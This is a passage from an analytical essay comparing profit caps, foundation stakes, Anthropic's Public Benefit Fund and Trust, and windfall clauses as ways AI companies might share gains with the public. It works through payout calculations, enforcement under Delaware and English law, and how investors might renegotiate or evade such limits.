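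- Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund starts with the 4.7 percent it held after the listing, and the board adds the full 2 percent at every step.

| Arrangement | Company worth $1 trillion | Company worth $10 trillion | Company worth $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's old caps, fixed | 73% ($725 billion) | 97% ($9.7 trillion) | 99.7% ($99.7 trillion) |
| OpenAI's old caps after 10 years of 20% increases | 0 | 83% ($8.3 trillion) | 98% ($98 trillion) |
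| OpenAI's old caps after 20 years of 20% increases | 0 | 0 | 89% ($89 trillion) |
| OpenAI Foundation, shares only | 26% ($260 billion) | 26% ($2.6 trillion) | 26% ($26 trillion) |
| OpenAI Foundation, shares and warrant | 26% ($260 billion) | 30% ($3 trillion) | 34% ($34 trillion) |
| Anthropic's Fund | 4.7% ($47 billion) | 12% ($1.2 trillion) | 20% ($20 trillion) |
| Windfall clause | 0 | 0.7% ($70 billion) | 14% ($14 trillion) |

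Fixed caps pay by far the most at all three values. The journalist Garrison Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to calculate a value of $30.9 trillion for OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who quotes the calculation on the blog thezvi, calls it "deeply silly" as a forecast. At that value, the nonprofit would have received about 99 percent of the money under fixed caps, and Microsoft's $92 billion would have been 0.3 percent.

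Assuming that the company pays out its whole value at once slightly understates what the nonprofit would have received. A company worth $1 trillion that paid out a steady $40 billion a year would take almost seven years to pay out the $275 billion allowed under the caps, and the nonprofit would receive every payment after that. If future payments are discounted at 4 percent a year, the rate that makes $40 billion a year worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit's share is 76 percent of the company's value, compared with 73 percent if everything is paid at once.

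The $275 billion total is a more serious weakness. The columnist Matt Levine estimated almost the same total, $272 billion, but Mowshowitz thinks that was too low even at the time and points out that OpenAI has raised more money since. If OpenAI had kept its old structure and raised another $100 billion with caps of 6 times the investment, the total would have grown to $875 billion. The nonprofit would then have received only 12.5 percent of a $1 trillion company, less than half of what its shares give it now, but still 91 percent of a $10 trillion company.

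The 13 percent figure for the warrant is a mid-range estimate based on the value EconoTimes reports. If the warrant covered 8 to 23 percent of the company, the Foundation would own 29 to 33 percent of a $10 trillion company and 31 to 39 percent of a $100 trillion one.

Anthropic's registration statement, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), clarifies two of the Fund's terms. Each milestone requires a share price 50 percent above the previous one, starting from the $83 at which Anthropic sold its shares to the public (Anthropic 2026). To meet a milestone, the closing price must be above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average over the last ten days must also be above it.

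Each addition consists of new shares equal to 2 percent of the existing total, so it slightly dilutes the shares the Fund already has. After *n* steps:

*Fund's largest possible stake = 1 − 0.953 ÷ 1.02^n*

Anthropic would have passed four milestones at a value of $10 trillion. At $100 trillion it would have passed nine, falling just short of the tenth because the new shares hold down the share price.

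The Fund is only part of what Anthropic says it will dedicate to the public good. If the co-founders and employees kept their pledges, and the company matched the employees' gifts as promised, that would add about 11 percentage points at $10 trillion. The total would be around 23 percent, close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent.

### When OpenAI's old terms would have paid more

OpenAI's nonprofit gave up a claim that paid nothing in most outcomes for one that pays something in all of them. The point at which the old claim becomes the better one follows from a short calculation. Let *C* be the total of all the caps, *D* the total that OpenAI ever distributes, and *s* the nonprofit's fraction of the shares. Once the caps are full, the nonprofit would have received *D − C* under the old terms. It now receives *s × D*. The old terms pay more when:

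*D − C > s × D, or D > C ÷ (1 − s)*

The nonprofit would get the same amount from a 26 percent stake as from the capped arrangement if the company were worth about 1.35 times *C*, the total of the caps. If the caps add up to $275 billion, this crossover is at $372 billion, and the nonprofit would get about $97 billion either way. Counting the 2 percent that the nonprofit was to receive until the other holders reached their caps would lower the crossover only to about $364 billion.

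OpenAI was already worth about $500 billion when it made the exchange, well above this point. That valuation is some evidence about future payouts but not a forecast of them, because it averages over outcomes in which OpenAI fails and outcomes in which it pays trillions.

The same figures do set a minimum value for the nonprofit's old claim. The capped holders could never have received more than $275 billion in total, so if all the claims on OpenAI were together worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's must have been worth at least $225 billion. The nonprofit received shares worth $130 billion and a warrant that it later valued at about $27 billion, which together are about $68 billion less than that minimum.

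Mowshowitz puts the loss much higher, at more than $250 billion and plausibly more than $500 billion. A loss of $250 billion at the 2025 valuation would mean the capped claims were worth only about $120 billion, which is possible if most outcomes paid investors little and a few paid trillions. A loss of $500 billion would have been impossible at that valuation, because the whole company was worth $500 billion. But Mowshowitz was also considering a listing at $1 trillion, where the old terms pay $725 billion and the new shares $260 billion, a difference of $465 billion.

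All of these estimates depend on the caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Not For Private Gain concluded that, for this reason, nobody outside the company could fully assess the deal. If the caps added up to $343 billion or more, the $68 billion gap disappears, and only about $11 billion of extra investment capped at 6 times would have raised them that far. The $500 billion price was also what investors would pay for ordinary shares, and they might have paid less for OpenAI under its old terms. So the minimum is a good reason to ask for the valuation the nonprofit's board relied on, but it does not prove that the board sold too cheaply.

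### Dilution, the warrant and a larger company

Microsoft's experience suggests how fast new shares could dilute the nonprofit's stake. According to OpenAI's published figures, the funding rounds before the recapitalization reduced Microsoft's percentage by about a sixth. If the Foundation's stake shrank by the same proportion, it would fall to 21.6 percent.

| The nonprofit's stake | Crossover as a multiple of the caps | Crossover if the caps total $275 billion |
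|---|---|---|
| 19 percent, the most implied by a $30 billion stake reported in January 2025 | 1.23 | $340 billion |
| 21.6 percent, after dilution like Microsoft's | 1.28 | $351 billion |
| 26 percent, as agreed | 1.35 | $372 billion |
| 50 percent, about what Mowshowitz thought fair | 2 | $550 billion |

Dilution therefore slightly lowers the crossover point above which the old terms look better, but never below *C*. Under the old structure, raising money from new capped investors pushed the crossover up.

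The warrant does not change the crossover if the caps are anywhere near $275 billion, because it starts to pay only at a company value of about $5 trillion, where the old terms already pay far more. It would change the crossover only if the caps had grown beyond about $3.7 trillion. To match the old terms at $10 trillion, the warrant would have to yield about 26 new shares for every existing share.

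The Foundation would have a stronger financial interest in growth above the set price, where it would gain about 35 cents from each extra dollar of OpenAI's value, compared with 26 cents below it. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favor speed when caution would serve the public better, and that its safety committee might be less strict with a new model. This is a fair concern, particularly in the last years before 2040 if the share price is close to the set price. But under the old terms, the nonprofit would have gained nearly all of each extra dollar once the profit caps were reached, so its financial interest in an enormous OpenAI was stronger, though it had no deadline.

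The most important objection to the crossover is that it compares two companies of the same size, while OpenAI expected the exchange to help it grow. If the exchange makes total distributions *g* times as large as they would otherwise have been, the old terms pay more only when:

*D > C ÷ (1 − s × g)*

Here *D* is what OpenAI would have distributed under the old terms. If the exchange doubles the company's payouts, the crossover rises from $372 billion to about $573 billion. The nonprofit would be better off in every outcome only if the exchange made OpenAI nearly four times as large. A doubling is conceivable if the alternative was running short of computing power while competitors kept spending. But for outcomes in the trillions, where most of the old claim's value lay, even a doubling falls well short of compensating the nonprofit.

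### A cap that rises 20 percent a year

Under the terms reported in 2023, the caps were to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would make them about 6.2 times as high after 10 years and 38 times as high after 20. If the increases applied to every holder, the total would rise from $275 billion in 2025 to $1.7 trillion in 2035 and $10.5 trillion in 2045. The crossover, above which the old terms would pay the nonprofit more than its present shares, would rise to about $2.3 trillion and then $14 trillion. A nonprofit that expected OpenAI to take 20 years to distribute $10 trillion would therefore be better off with its present shares, because under the old terms the caps would still not have been reached.

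Such a cap binds only if total payouts catch up with it. Suppose OpenAI paid its first $20 billion in 2030 and raised the payment by 20 percent every year. The cap would be $684 billion in 2030 and would also grow by 20 percent a year, so the investors would never reach it. If the payments grew by 40 percent a year instead, the investors would reach the cap in 2045, when OpenAI would be paying out $3.1 trillion a year.

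A rising cap also leaves room for very high returns. An investor with an original cap of 6 times who waited 20 years could receive 230 times the investment, or about 31 percent a year. However long an investor waits, the permitted return never drops below 20 percent a year, so a rising cap, unlike a fixed one, only limits investors who earn more than that. Hardly any investment sustains 20 percent a year for decades.

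Very high multiples are less alarming when the original investment was small. The 100-times cap on the first round would have become about 3,800 times by 2045. The five known first-round investors put in $133 million, so their combined cap would have been about $510 billion, or 5 percent of a $10 trillion company. Microsoft's $92 billion cap would have grown to about $3.5 trillion, which is larger because Microsoft invested nearly a hundred times as much as those five.

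### Why a windfall clause pays so little at first

At 25 times profit, the profit thresholds that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed for the windfall clause correspond to these company values:

- Below $3 trillion, the company owes nothing.
- Between $3 trillion and $30 trillion, it owes 1 percent of the profit in that band, so the total never exceeds 0.9 percent of its profit.
- Between $30 trillion and $300 trillion, it owes 20 percent of the profit in that band.
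- Above $300 trillion, it owes half of each further dollar.

A company worth $10 trillion would earn $400 billion a year and owe $2.8 billion under the clause. One worth $100 trillion would earn $4 trillion, about 3.3 percent of gross world product, and owe $571 billion. The clause would pay more than the Foundation's 26 percent only above a company value of about $400 trillion, at which the company's profits would equal 13 percent of gross world product.

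Investors often pay far more than 25 times profit for a company they expect to grow, which delays the payments further. The company worth $100 trillion would owe 14 percent of its profit if valued at 25 times profit, 8.5 percent at 50 times, and about 18 percent at 10 times. OpenAI was still losing money in 2026, so it would owe nothing despite its $1.25 trillion valuation.

A company worth $100 trillion would probably exist in a much richer world. If gross world product doubled to $240 trillion, the company's annual payment would fall from $571 billion to $342 billion, because the clause's thresholds rise with gross world product. A company could therefore become by far the most valuable in history and pay the public almost nothing under the clause.

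### A shareholder who plans to give the money away

Some shareholders intend to give away what they earn. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation held a capped interest in OpenAI, and Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz put their uncapped Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. If AI becomes extremely valuable, a cap would reduce what such donors receive just when they may most want money to give. Many people may have lost their jobs by then, and the work of keeping AI safe may be more urgent.

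Suppose such a donor paid $1 million for 10 of Tern's 100 shares. Tern caps returns at ten times the investment, so the donor can receive at most $10 million. The donor thinks a dollar would do three times as much good in the extraordinary outcome as in the others.

| Outcome at Tern | Chance | Capped shares pay | Uncapped shares pay | Good done by each dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern fails | 70 percent | $0 | $0 | 1 |
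| Tern pays out $60 million | 20 percent | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |
| Tern pays out $1 billion | 10 percent | $10 million | $100 million | 3 |

An ordinary investor would compare the average payouts, which are $2.2 million with the cap and $11.2 million without it. The donor counts the payout in the extraordinary outcome at three times its amount, and so compares $4.2 million with $31.2 million. The cap reduces the shares' value by about 80 percent for the ordinary investor and about 87 percent for the donor.

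A lower price for capped shares would not fully solve the donor's problem. If the market priced both kinds by their average payout, the same money would buy about five times as many capped shares. Those would be worth $21.4 million to the donor, about a third less than the uncapped ones. Pricing by average payout gives no extra weight to the extraordinary outcome, so the discount on capped shares is too small for a donor who cares more about that outcome.

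The money above the cap goes to Tern's charity, which in the extraordinary outcome receives the $90 million that the donor's shares would otherwise have earned. If the donor thinks the charity would spend it as well as they would, the cap does not reduce the good done, because the same $100 million goes to good causes. If the donor thinks each of the charity's dollars would do only half as much good, the capped shares and the charity's extra money are together worth $17.7 million, compared with $31.2 million for uncapped shares. So when the cap affects only the donor's shares, the charity's receipts fully make up for the loss only if the charity is at least as good at giving as the donor.

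This reasoning applies to a donor deciding whether to keep a cap on shares they already own. A donor choosing between capped shares in one company and uncapped shares in another should ignore what the charity receives, because if the donor didn't buy the capped shares, somebody else would own them and the charity would receive the same excess.

A cap on every investor is a much better bargain for the donor. In the extraordinary outcome at Tern, it costs the donor $90 million but brings the charity $900 million, most of which would otherwise go to shareholders with no plans to give it away. Because the donor owns 10% of the company, the donor should want the cap as long as a dollar given to the charity does more than 10 cents' worth of good by the donor's standards.

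If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, removing fixed caps would bring a donor with 0.1 percent of the shares at most $10 billion, and the nonprofit would receive about $7.1 trillion less. The exchange would be worthwhile for the donor only if the money the nonprofit lost would have done less than one seven-hundredth as much good per dollar as the donor's own. Even a poorly run charity might do more good than that, although the last of several trillion dollars would be hard to spend well.

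The donor gave extra weight to the extraordinary outcome because displaced workers and safety research would need money then. If a nonprofit with similar aims already had trillions to spend on them, an extra dollar from the donor might do no more good than in an ordinary year, which would remove one of the main reasons for wanting uncapped shares.

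## Who could enforce the limits, and who could undo them

The amount charity would receive from a $10 trillion company depends on whether the company keeps its promises. If it broke one, someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular case, would have to sue. A person who loses a job to AI almost never has standing, even against a company whose charter commits it to benefiting humanity.

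| Arrangement | Who could sue | Whom they would sue | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's old profit cap | The nonprofit, or a state attorney general | The partnership, or investors it had overpaid | Repayment of the excess |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares and warrant | The Foundation, or an attorney general if its board neglects them | OpenAI Group, or the Foundation's directors | Delivery of shares, or removal of directors |
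| Directors' duty to balance profit and mission | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The directors | A halt to a decision, and rarely damages |
| Anthropic's Trust | The trustees, the company, the founders, or holders of 10 percent for a year | The trustees or the company | Compliance with the trust agreement |
| Anthropic's Fund | Probably nobody outside Anthropic, except shareholders | Anthropic's directors | Very little, since the Fund owes nobody a payment |
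| Founders' pledges | Probably nobody | The founder | Nothing |
| Windfall clause | The distributor | The company | Payment, or delivery of shares |

### Charities, donors and attorneys general

O'Keefe and colleagues note that state attorneys general are usually the only people who can sue a nonprofit's managers for misusing its money, but have little incentive to do so. Such a case can take years, and most of the people it would help may live in other states or countries.

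If OpenAI Group refused to honor the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract, like any other warrant holder. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be deciding whether to sue a company they help run. If they let the matter drop, an attorney general could sue them for neglecting a charitable asset. California's conditions for the recapitalization help because a written commitment is easier to enforce than a general duty to serve humanity.

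Anthropic's Trust is not a charity. Morley and colleagues cite the section of Delaware law that allows trusts for noncharitable purposes. The Fund is an ordinary subsidiary. An attorney general's powers over charitable assets therefore probably do not apply to either.

Donors usually lose control of a gift after making it, unless they attached conditions. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did little to clarify how far such conditions go, because he lost for suing too late. A charity, by contrast, can sometimes get an American court to enforce a promised gift, even if the donor gets nothing in return. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five installments and dies after paying two, and the estate has to pay the rest. Anthropic's founders seem to have avoided any such obligation, since the prospectus describes their pledges as revocable.

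To address the shortage of plaintiffs, the law professor Geoffrey Manne has proposed that a nonprofit's charter give an outside organization, which he calls a contract plaintiff, the right to inspect the nonprofit's affairs and sue its managers if they stray from its purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend this arrangement for a windfall fund. OpenAI and Anthropic could both appoint a contract plaintiff without waiting for a change in the law.

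### Shareholders' suits against a public benefit corporation

Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for striking the wrong balance only if they together own at least 2 percent of its shares. At a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2 percent.

Anthropic's listing greatly lowered the stake that shareholders need to sue. Two percent of the company was worth about $30 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, but plaintiffs now need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at that price. Non-voting shares appear to count too, so a charity that received $2 million of stock from an employee might be able to sue to enforce the mission. OpenAI is still private, so plaintiffs there need 2 percent, or about $25 billion of shares at its November valuation, which very few holders have.

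Winning a lawsuit is much harder than meeting the threshold for bringing one, because the law protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. Failing to strike the right balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty either, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter is stricter. Since a Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, a successful plaintiff would more likely get an order stopping a decision than money.

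A recent case shows how strong this protection is. MPower Financing, a student lender and public benefit corporation, was running short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaking the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders offered new funding that would raise their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. A committee of independent directors accepted the offer after taking advice and looking for alternatives. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the best price, as directors of an ordinary company must when they sell control.

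The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in July 2026. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the court did not apply the best-price rule because the rule conflicts with the duty to balance several interests. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent, and they criticized only its search for a better price, not how it weighed the other interests. The court left open whether it might examine a sale of control at a public benefit corporation more closely in another case.

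The ruling gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's directors more freedom to refuse a lucrative offer that would harm the mission. But it would also protect directors who put profit first, as long as they had no conflict of interest and kept careful minutes.

### Enforcing Anthropic's Trust

Outside shareholders would have needed about $100 billion of stock at the offer price to qualify to enforce the trust agreement against the trustees, who elect most of Anthropic's directors. They would have needed about $2 million of stock to qualify to sue the directors themselves.

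The trustees have a stronger position if Anthropic breaks the rules. If they elected a director and the company refused to seat that person, they could use Delaware's fast procedure for disputes over who is validly a director. The judge would not have to value anything, which makes a right to elect directors easier to enforce than a right to a share of future profits.

### The remedies problem

A law student argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that English courts might not be able to enforce the windfall clause's promise of money properly. The argument is mostly about a company that breaks the agreement before it makes windfall profits. A court would then have to value a payment that may never come due, whereas once the profits have arrived, the distributor is owed a definite sum and can sue for it.

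Suppose a company that has signed the clause sells its most promising AI system to a buyer that has not, and the distributor loses its chance of a $170 billion payment. If the distributor can convince a judge that the chance was 30 percent, its loss is about $51 billion. At 1 percent, the loss is $1.7 billion. If the judge dismisses the claim as "remote speculation", the distributor gets nothing. The company has most of the evidence and a strong incentive to play down its own technology.

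The court could instead order the company to carry out its promise, a remedy called specific performance. But English judges tend to refuse this when money would be an adequate substitute, when the promise was a pure gift, or when the order would make the company break a contract with an innocent third party. A buyer who knew nothing of the clause could therefore keep the AI system.

Weak remedies also give a company a reason to default. For example, a company that owes $170 billion might expect a 60 percent chance of losing in court and legal costs of $3 billion. Refusing to pay would then cost it $105 billion on average. Financially, it should pay only if its chance of losing is at least 98 percent. This leaves out the damage to its reputation, which the law student acknowledges could be large.

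The AI researcher Jan Leike makes a related argument about legal budgets in a 2020 critique, posted online as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. A company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year, while the people drafting it might have $10 million. Leike doubts that courts have ever dealt with such an imbalance. In the "McLibel" case, two campaigners spent about £30,000 and McDonald's reportedly spent several million on its legal team, a ratio of less than 1,000 to 1.

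Leike admits that these numbers are made up. Under the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe a smaller amount, about $2 trillion, and it would never make sense to spend more than that to avoid paying. The ratio also compares the cost of drafting a contract with the cost of fighting over it later. A distributor with a claim worth $2 trillion could hire excellent lawyers by promising them a small part of the proceeds. American states did something similar when they sued the tobacco companies, and their legal fees came to more than $8 billion. Extra spending on lawyers also stops helping at some point, as a commenter on Leike's critique points out.

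Leike's argument is stronger as a warning about loopholes, because the company needs only one trick that the drafters failed to anticipate years earlier to escape the limits.

### Making the promise easier to enforce

Some of the legal difficulties are fairly easy to fix. The distributor could do something in return for the promise, such as publicizing the company's generosity, so that the agreement is not a pure gift. The contract could name a panel of experts to value any loss, although the company would push for experts who doubted that AI would earn windfall profits.

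The contract could also impose a penalty for default. If the penalty doubled the $170 billion debt, the company in the example would be better off paying whenever its chance of losing in court was above about 49 percent. English courts refuse to enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. Delaware is more permissive about mergers, according to *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025). Its corporate code now allows penalty clauses in merger agreements, and its courts have deferred to specific performance terms. Drafters of a windfall clause could not count on the same treatment, because the clause is not a merger agreement.

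A better solution is to reduce what the distributor would have to ask a court for, which a company could do by handing over shares when it signs. The distributor would then own part of the business, and the directors would owe it the same duties they owe other shareholders. Even if the company only promised the shares, an English court would be more willing to order it to deliver them if they were a special class that nobody could buy on the market.

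The company could also place the shares with a bank, with instructions to release them once audited profits passed a threshold. The company would then have to sue to stop the transfer, instead of the distributor having to sue to enforce it. The bank would still depend on the company's accounts, though, and new share issues could dilute the shares before the bank released them.

Staged transfers would limit how much is at risk at any moment. A company due to hand over half a percent of its shares every year for ten years would have transferred 3 percent after six. If it stopped, the distributor would know within a year, probably while the company was still weak enough to fear a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar advantage in public funds that hold AI shares from the start, because companies get used to them. A company that has never paid anything under a windfall clause may resist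 much harder when its first large payment is nearly due.

None of this would be enough against a company powerful enough to ignore or corrupt the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues list bribing and threatening judges among the dangers. They suggest choosing courts with reliable enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. The last suggestion could easily fail, because a company that refused to hand over its profits would probably refuse to hand over its AI too.

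### Why investors accept a limit and later rewrite it

A company may not have to break its promise if it can persuade the other party to change it. Tern, the imaginary company whose investors put in $10 million under a ten-times cap, shows why the other party might agree.

At the start, Tern has a 40 percent chance of paying out $60 million and a 1 percent chance of paying out $1 billion. The cap affects only the second outcome and costs the investors $9 million on average. They accept the cap because they still expect $25 million on average.

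Five years later, Tern's technology works. With another $100 million, the company has a 50 percent chance of paying out $1 billion, and without the money it will fail. New investors will provide the money if they can earn up to four times what they put in. But the old investors have a right to veto new funding, and the cap now costs them $250 million on average. They say they will consent only if the charity gives up part of its claim.

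| If Tern succeeds | Cap kept | Cap rewritten | Old investors use their veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investors receive | $400 million | $400 million | Nothing |
| Old investors receive | $100 million | $300 million | Nothing |
| Charity receives | $500 million | $300 million | Nothing |

Both sides lose everything if they can't agree, but the charity has five times as much to lose. The rewritten terms in the table divide the $600 million equally, a common assumption about bargaining when each side can block a deal. The charity gives up $200 million and is still far better off than it would be if Tern failed. Nobody has broken a contract, and the charity's directors can honestly defend their decision.

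The old investors' threat may be a bluff, since they would also lose their $100 million. But the charity's directors would have to risk the whole company to find out. Investors with large stakes in other AI companies could more easily hold out, particularly if a concession at Tern would help them get better terms elsewhere.

MPower's shareholders gave up most of their company because it needed cash quickly. OpenAI's recapitalization was similar in that SoftBank made $22.5 billion conditional on it. Anthropic is less exposed to this kind of pressure for now because it has raised so much by selling shares. But Zinner puts its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and it may still want conditional funding from its suppliers, such as up to $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD. Nothing public suggests that any supplier has used these conditions to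 press for changes in Anthropic's governance.

The charity would do better if the old investors had no veto over new funding. Tern could then accept the new investors' money under the existing cap. Raising money early also helps, because a company with several years of cash can refuse bad terms.

The charity might also gain from being unable to change the cap on its own. Suppose any change needed approval from a regulator known to refuse every request. The old investors would have to choose between $100 million if Tern succeeded and nothing at all, so they would probably let the funding go ahead. A regulator who might be persuaded would be less useful, because the investors would have a reason to wait.

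An automatic penalty could have a similar effect. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom can provide up to $42 billion of notes to cover Anthropic's rent for chips. The interest rate is normally 9 percent, but rises to 13 percent for notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". If all the notes carried the higher rate, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion a year, and Broadcom would not need to prove a loss in court. A charity could ask for a comparable term giving it extra shares whenever the company weakened a limit.

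### Ways around a limit

In Delaware, an ordinary charter amendment needs the approval of the board and of a majority of the voting power. A class of shares also votes separately on any amendment that would damage its special rights, which protects a holder whose single share carries special powers. Unless the charter prevents it, the company can avoid that separate vote by merging into a new company with a different charter. At Anthropic, directors elected by the Trust could still refuse to approve the merger.

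Delaware has also made it easier to change a company's status. In 2020 it lowered the shareholder vote needed to become a public benefit corporation, as Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022) explains. The state no longer sets a special vote for giving up that status, so a company that wants a higher threshold has to write one into its charter.

A company could avoid a windfall clause by moving part of its business elsewhere, and the essay on remedies gives an example that would be hard to stop. A major shareholder privately believes that one unit of the company has an 80 percent chance of triggering the clause. The company sells the unit to another business for shares in that business, then distributes those shares to its own shareholders. If outsiders value the unit at $50 billion, the sale produces at most $50 billion of profit, well below the $120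 billion at which payments begin, so the shareholders keep an interest in the AI and owe nothing.

Counting the sale price as profit, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, works only if the price reflects the value of what is sold. It fails if the seller hides what it knows about that value and its shareholders own part of the buyer. An English court would disregard a sham company set up to evade the clause, but the buyer could be a real business that acted in good faith.

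The OpenAI Foundation has better protection, because OpenAI Group needs its approval to sell its main assets. However, a small research project might be sold before it counted as a main asset. Anthropic's trustees receive notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model, which gives them time to object through the board.

A company can reincorporate, moving its legal home to another state, if its board and shareholders agree. Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, a few months after a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's pay package. A windfall contract would still bind the company after a move, but the rules on directors' duties and shareholders' suits could change. The Foundation's power over OpenAI's board and the Trust's majority at Anthropic should make such a move difficult without their support.

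A profit cap limits what people receive as investors, but it does not necessarily cover salaries, consulting fees, interest or payments for supplies. The same person or company may receive several of these. Microsoft, for example, held a capped claim on OpenAI and also sold products built on OpenAI's models. If Anthropic had a profit cap, the interest on Broadcom's notes would fall outside it. If the notes reached the full $42 billion, interest at 9 percent would be nearly $3.8 billion in the first year. These are ordinary commercial terms, and Anthropic has no cap, but a company with one could avoid it by overpaying a supplier that is also an investor. The usual defense is to have directors with no stake in the deal check the price.

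A cap on payouts has no effect while a company keeps its profits and pays out nothing. Meanwhile, its investors can sell their stakes or wait for a chance to renegotiate. Under the terms OpenAI agreed in 2023, Microsoft's cap would also have risen by 20 percent a year while it waited. Owning shares protects a charity much better, because retained profits should raise the value of its stake along with everyone else's. Anthropic's Fund is the exception, because it could keep its shares forever without giving anything away.

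### How many people have to agree

A limit is harder to loosen when more people can refuse. Investors who would gain from the change don't add much protection, and two boards with mostly the same members should count as one. On that basis, the arrangements rank roughly as follows, starting with the hardest to change:

| Arrangement | Whose agreement matters | Independent parties |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause with an independent distributor | The company and the distributor | 2 |
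| Anthropic's Trust | The founders and the employees, or the trustees and several classes of shareholders | 2 |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | The Foundation's board, after notice to California's attorney general, who can sue | 1 |
| OpenAI's old profit cap | The nonprofit's board, since the investors would gain | 1 |
| Anthropic's Fund | Anthropic's board | 1 |
| Founders' pledges | Each founder, for his or her own pledge | 1 |

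The windfall clause, the top entry, is untested because no company is known to have signed one. If a charity distributed the money, an attorney general might also challenge a bad deal. The Trust is ranked by the easiest way to overrule it, which, according to Mowshowitz, is for the founders and employees to act together. Both groups work at the same company and own its shares, so counting them as separate parties may overstate their independence.

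An attorney general's credible threat to sue may protect the OpenAI Foundation's position almost as well as a veto would. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control. The old profit cap had less protection in practice. In 2023, OpenAI agreed to raise it every year, and there is no public sign that a regulator reviewed the increases.

### The case for allowing some change

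A limit that nobody can change is also risky, because the people who write it have to guess what AI will earn, who will need help and what governments will do, perhaps decades in advance. A windfall clause might use a measure of the world economy that statisticians later abandon. Trustees might prove incompetent. A company might need new money to survive, as MPower did, and if it went bankrupt, a charity's claim on it would be worth nothing, however secure.

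The shareholder override in the Trust's original design rested on similar reasoning. Morley and colleagues call the Trust "a kind of modest experiment". They write that, as a precaution, the same amendment rules covered the trust agreement, the company's charter and the main contracts between the company and the Trust, to keep anyone from weakening the Trust by changing a less protected document.

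The rules could also make changes harder to pass when they benefit the people proposing them. For example, investors might be able to accept a lower cap by a simple vote but need an independent body's consent to raise it. Delaying any increase would also help. If a higher cap applied only to payouts made at least five years after everyone approved it, Tern's old investors would have much less to gain from holding up urgent funding, while the charity could still correct a real mistake.
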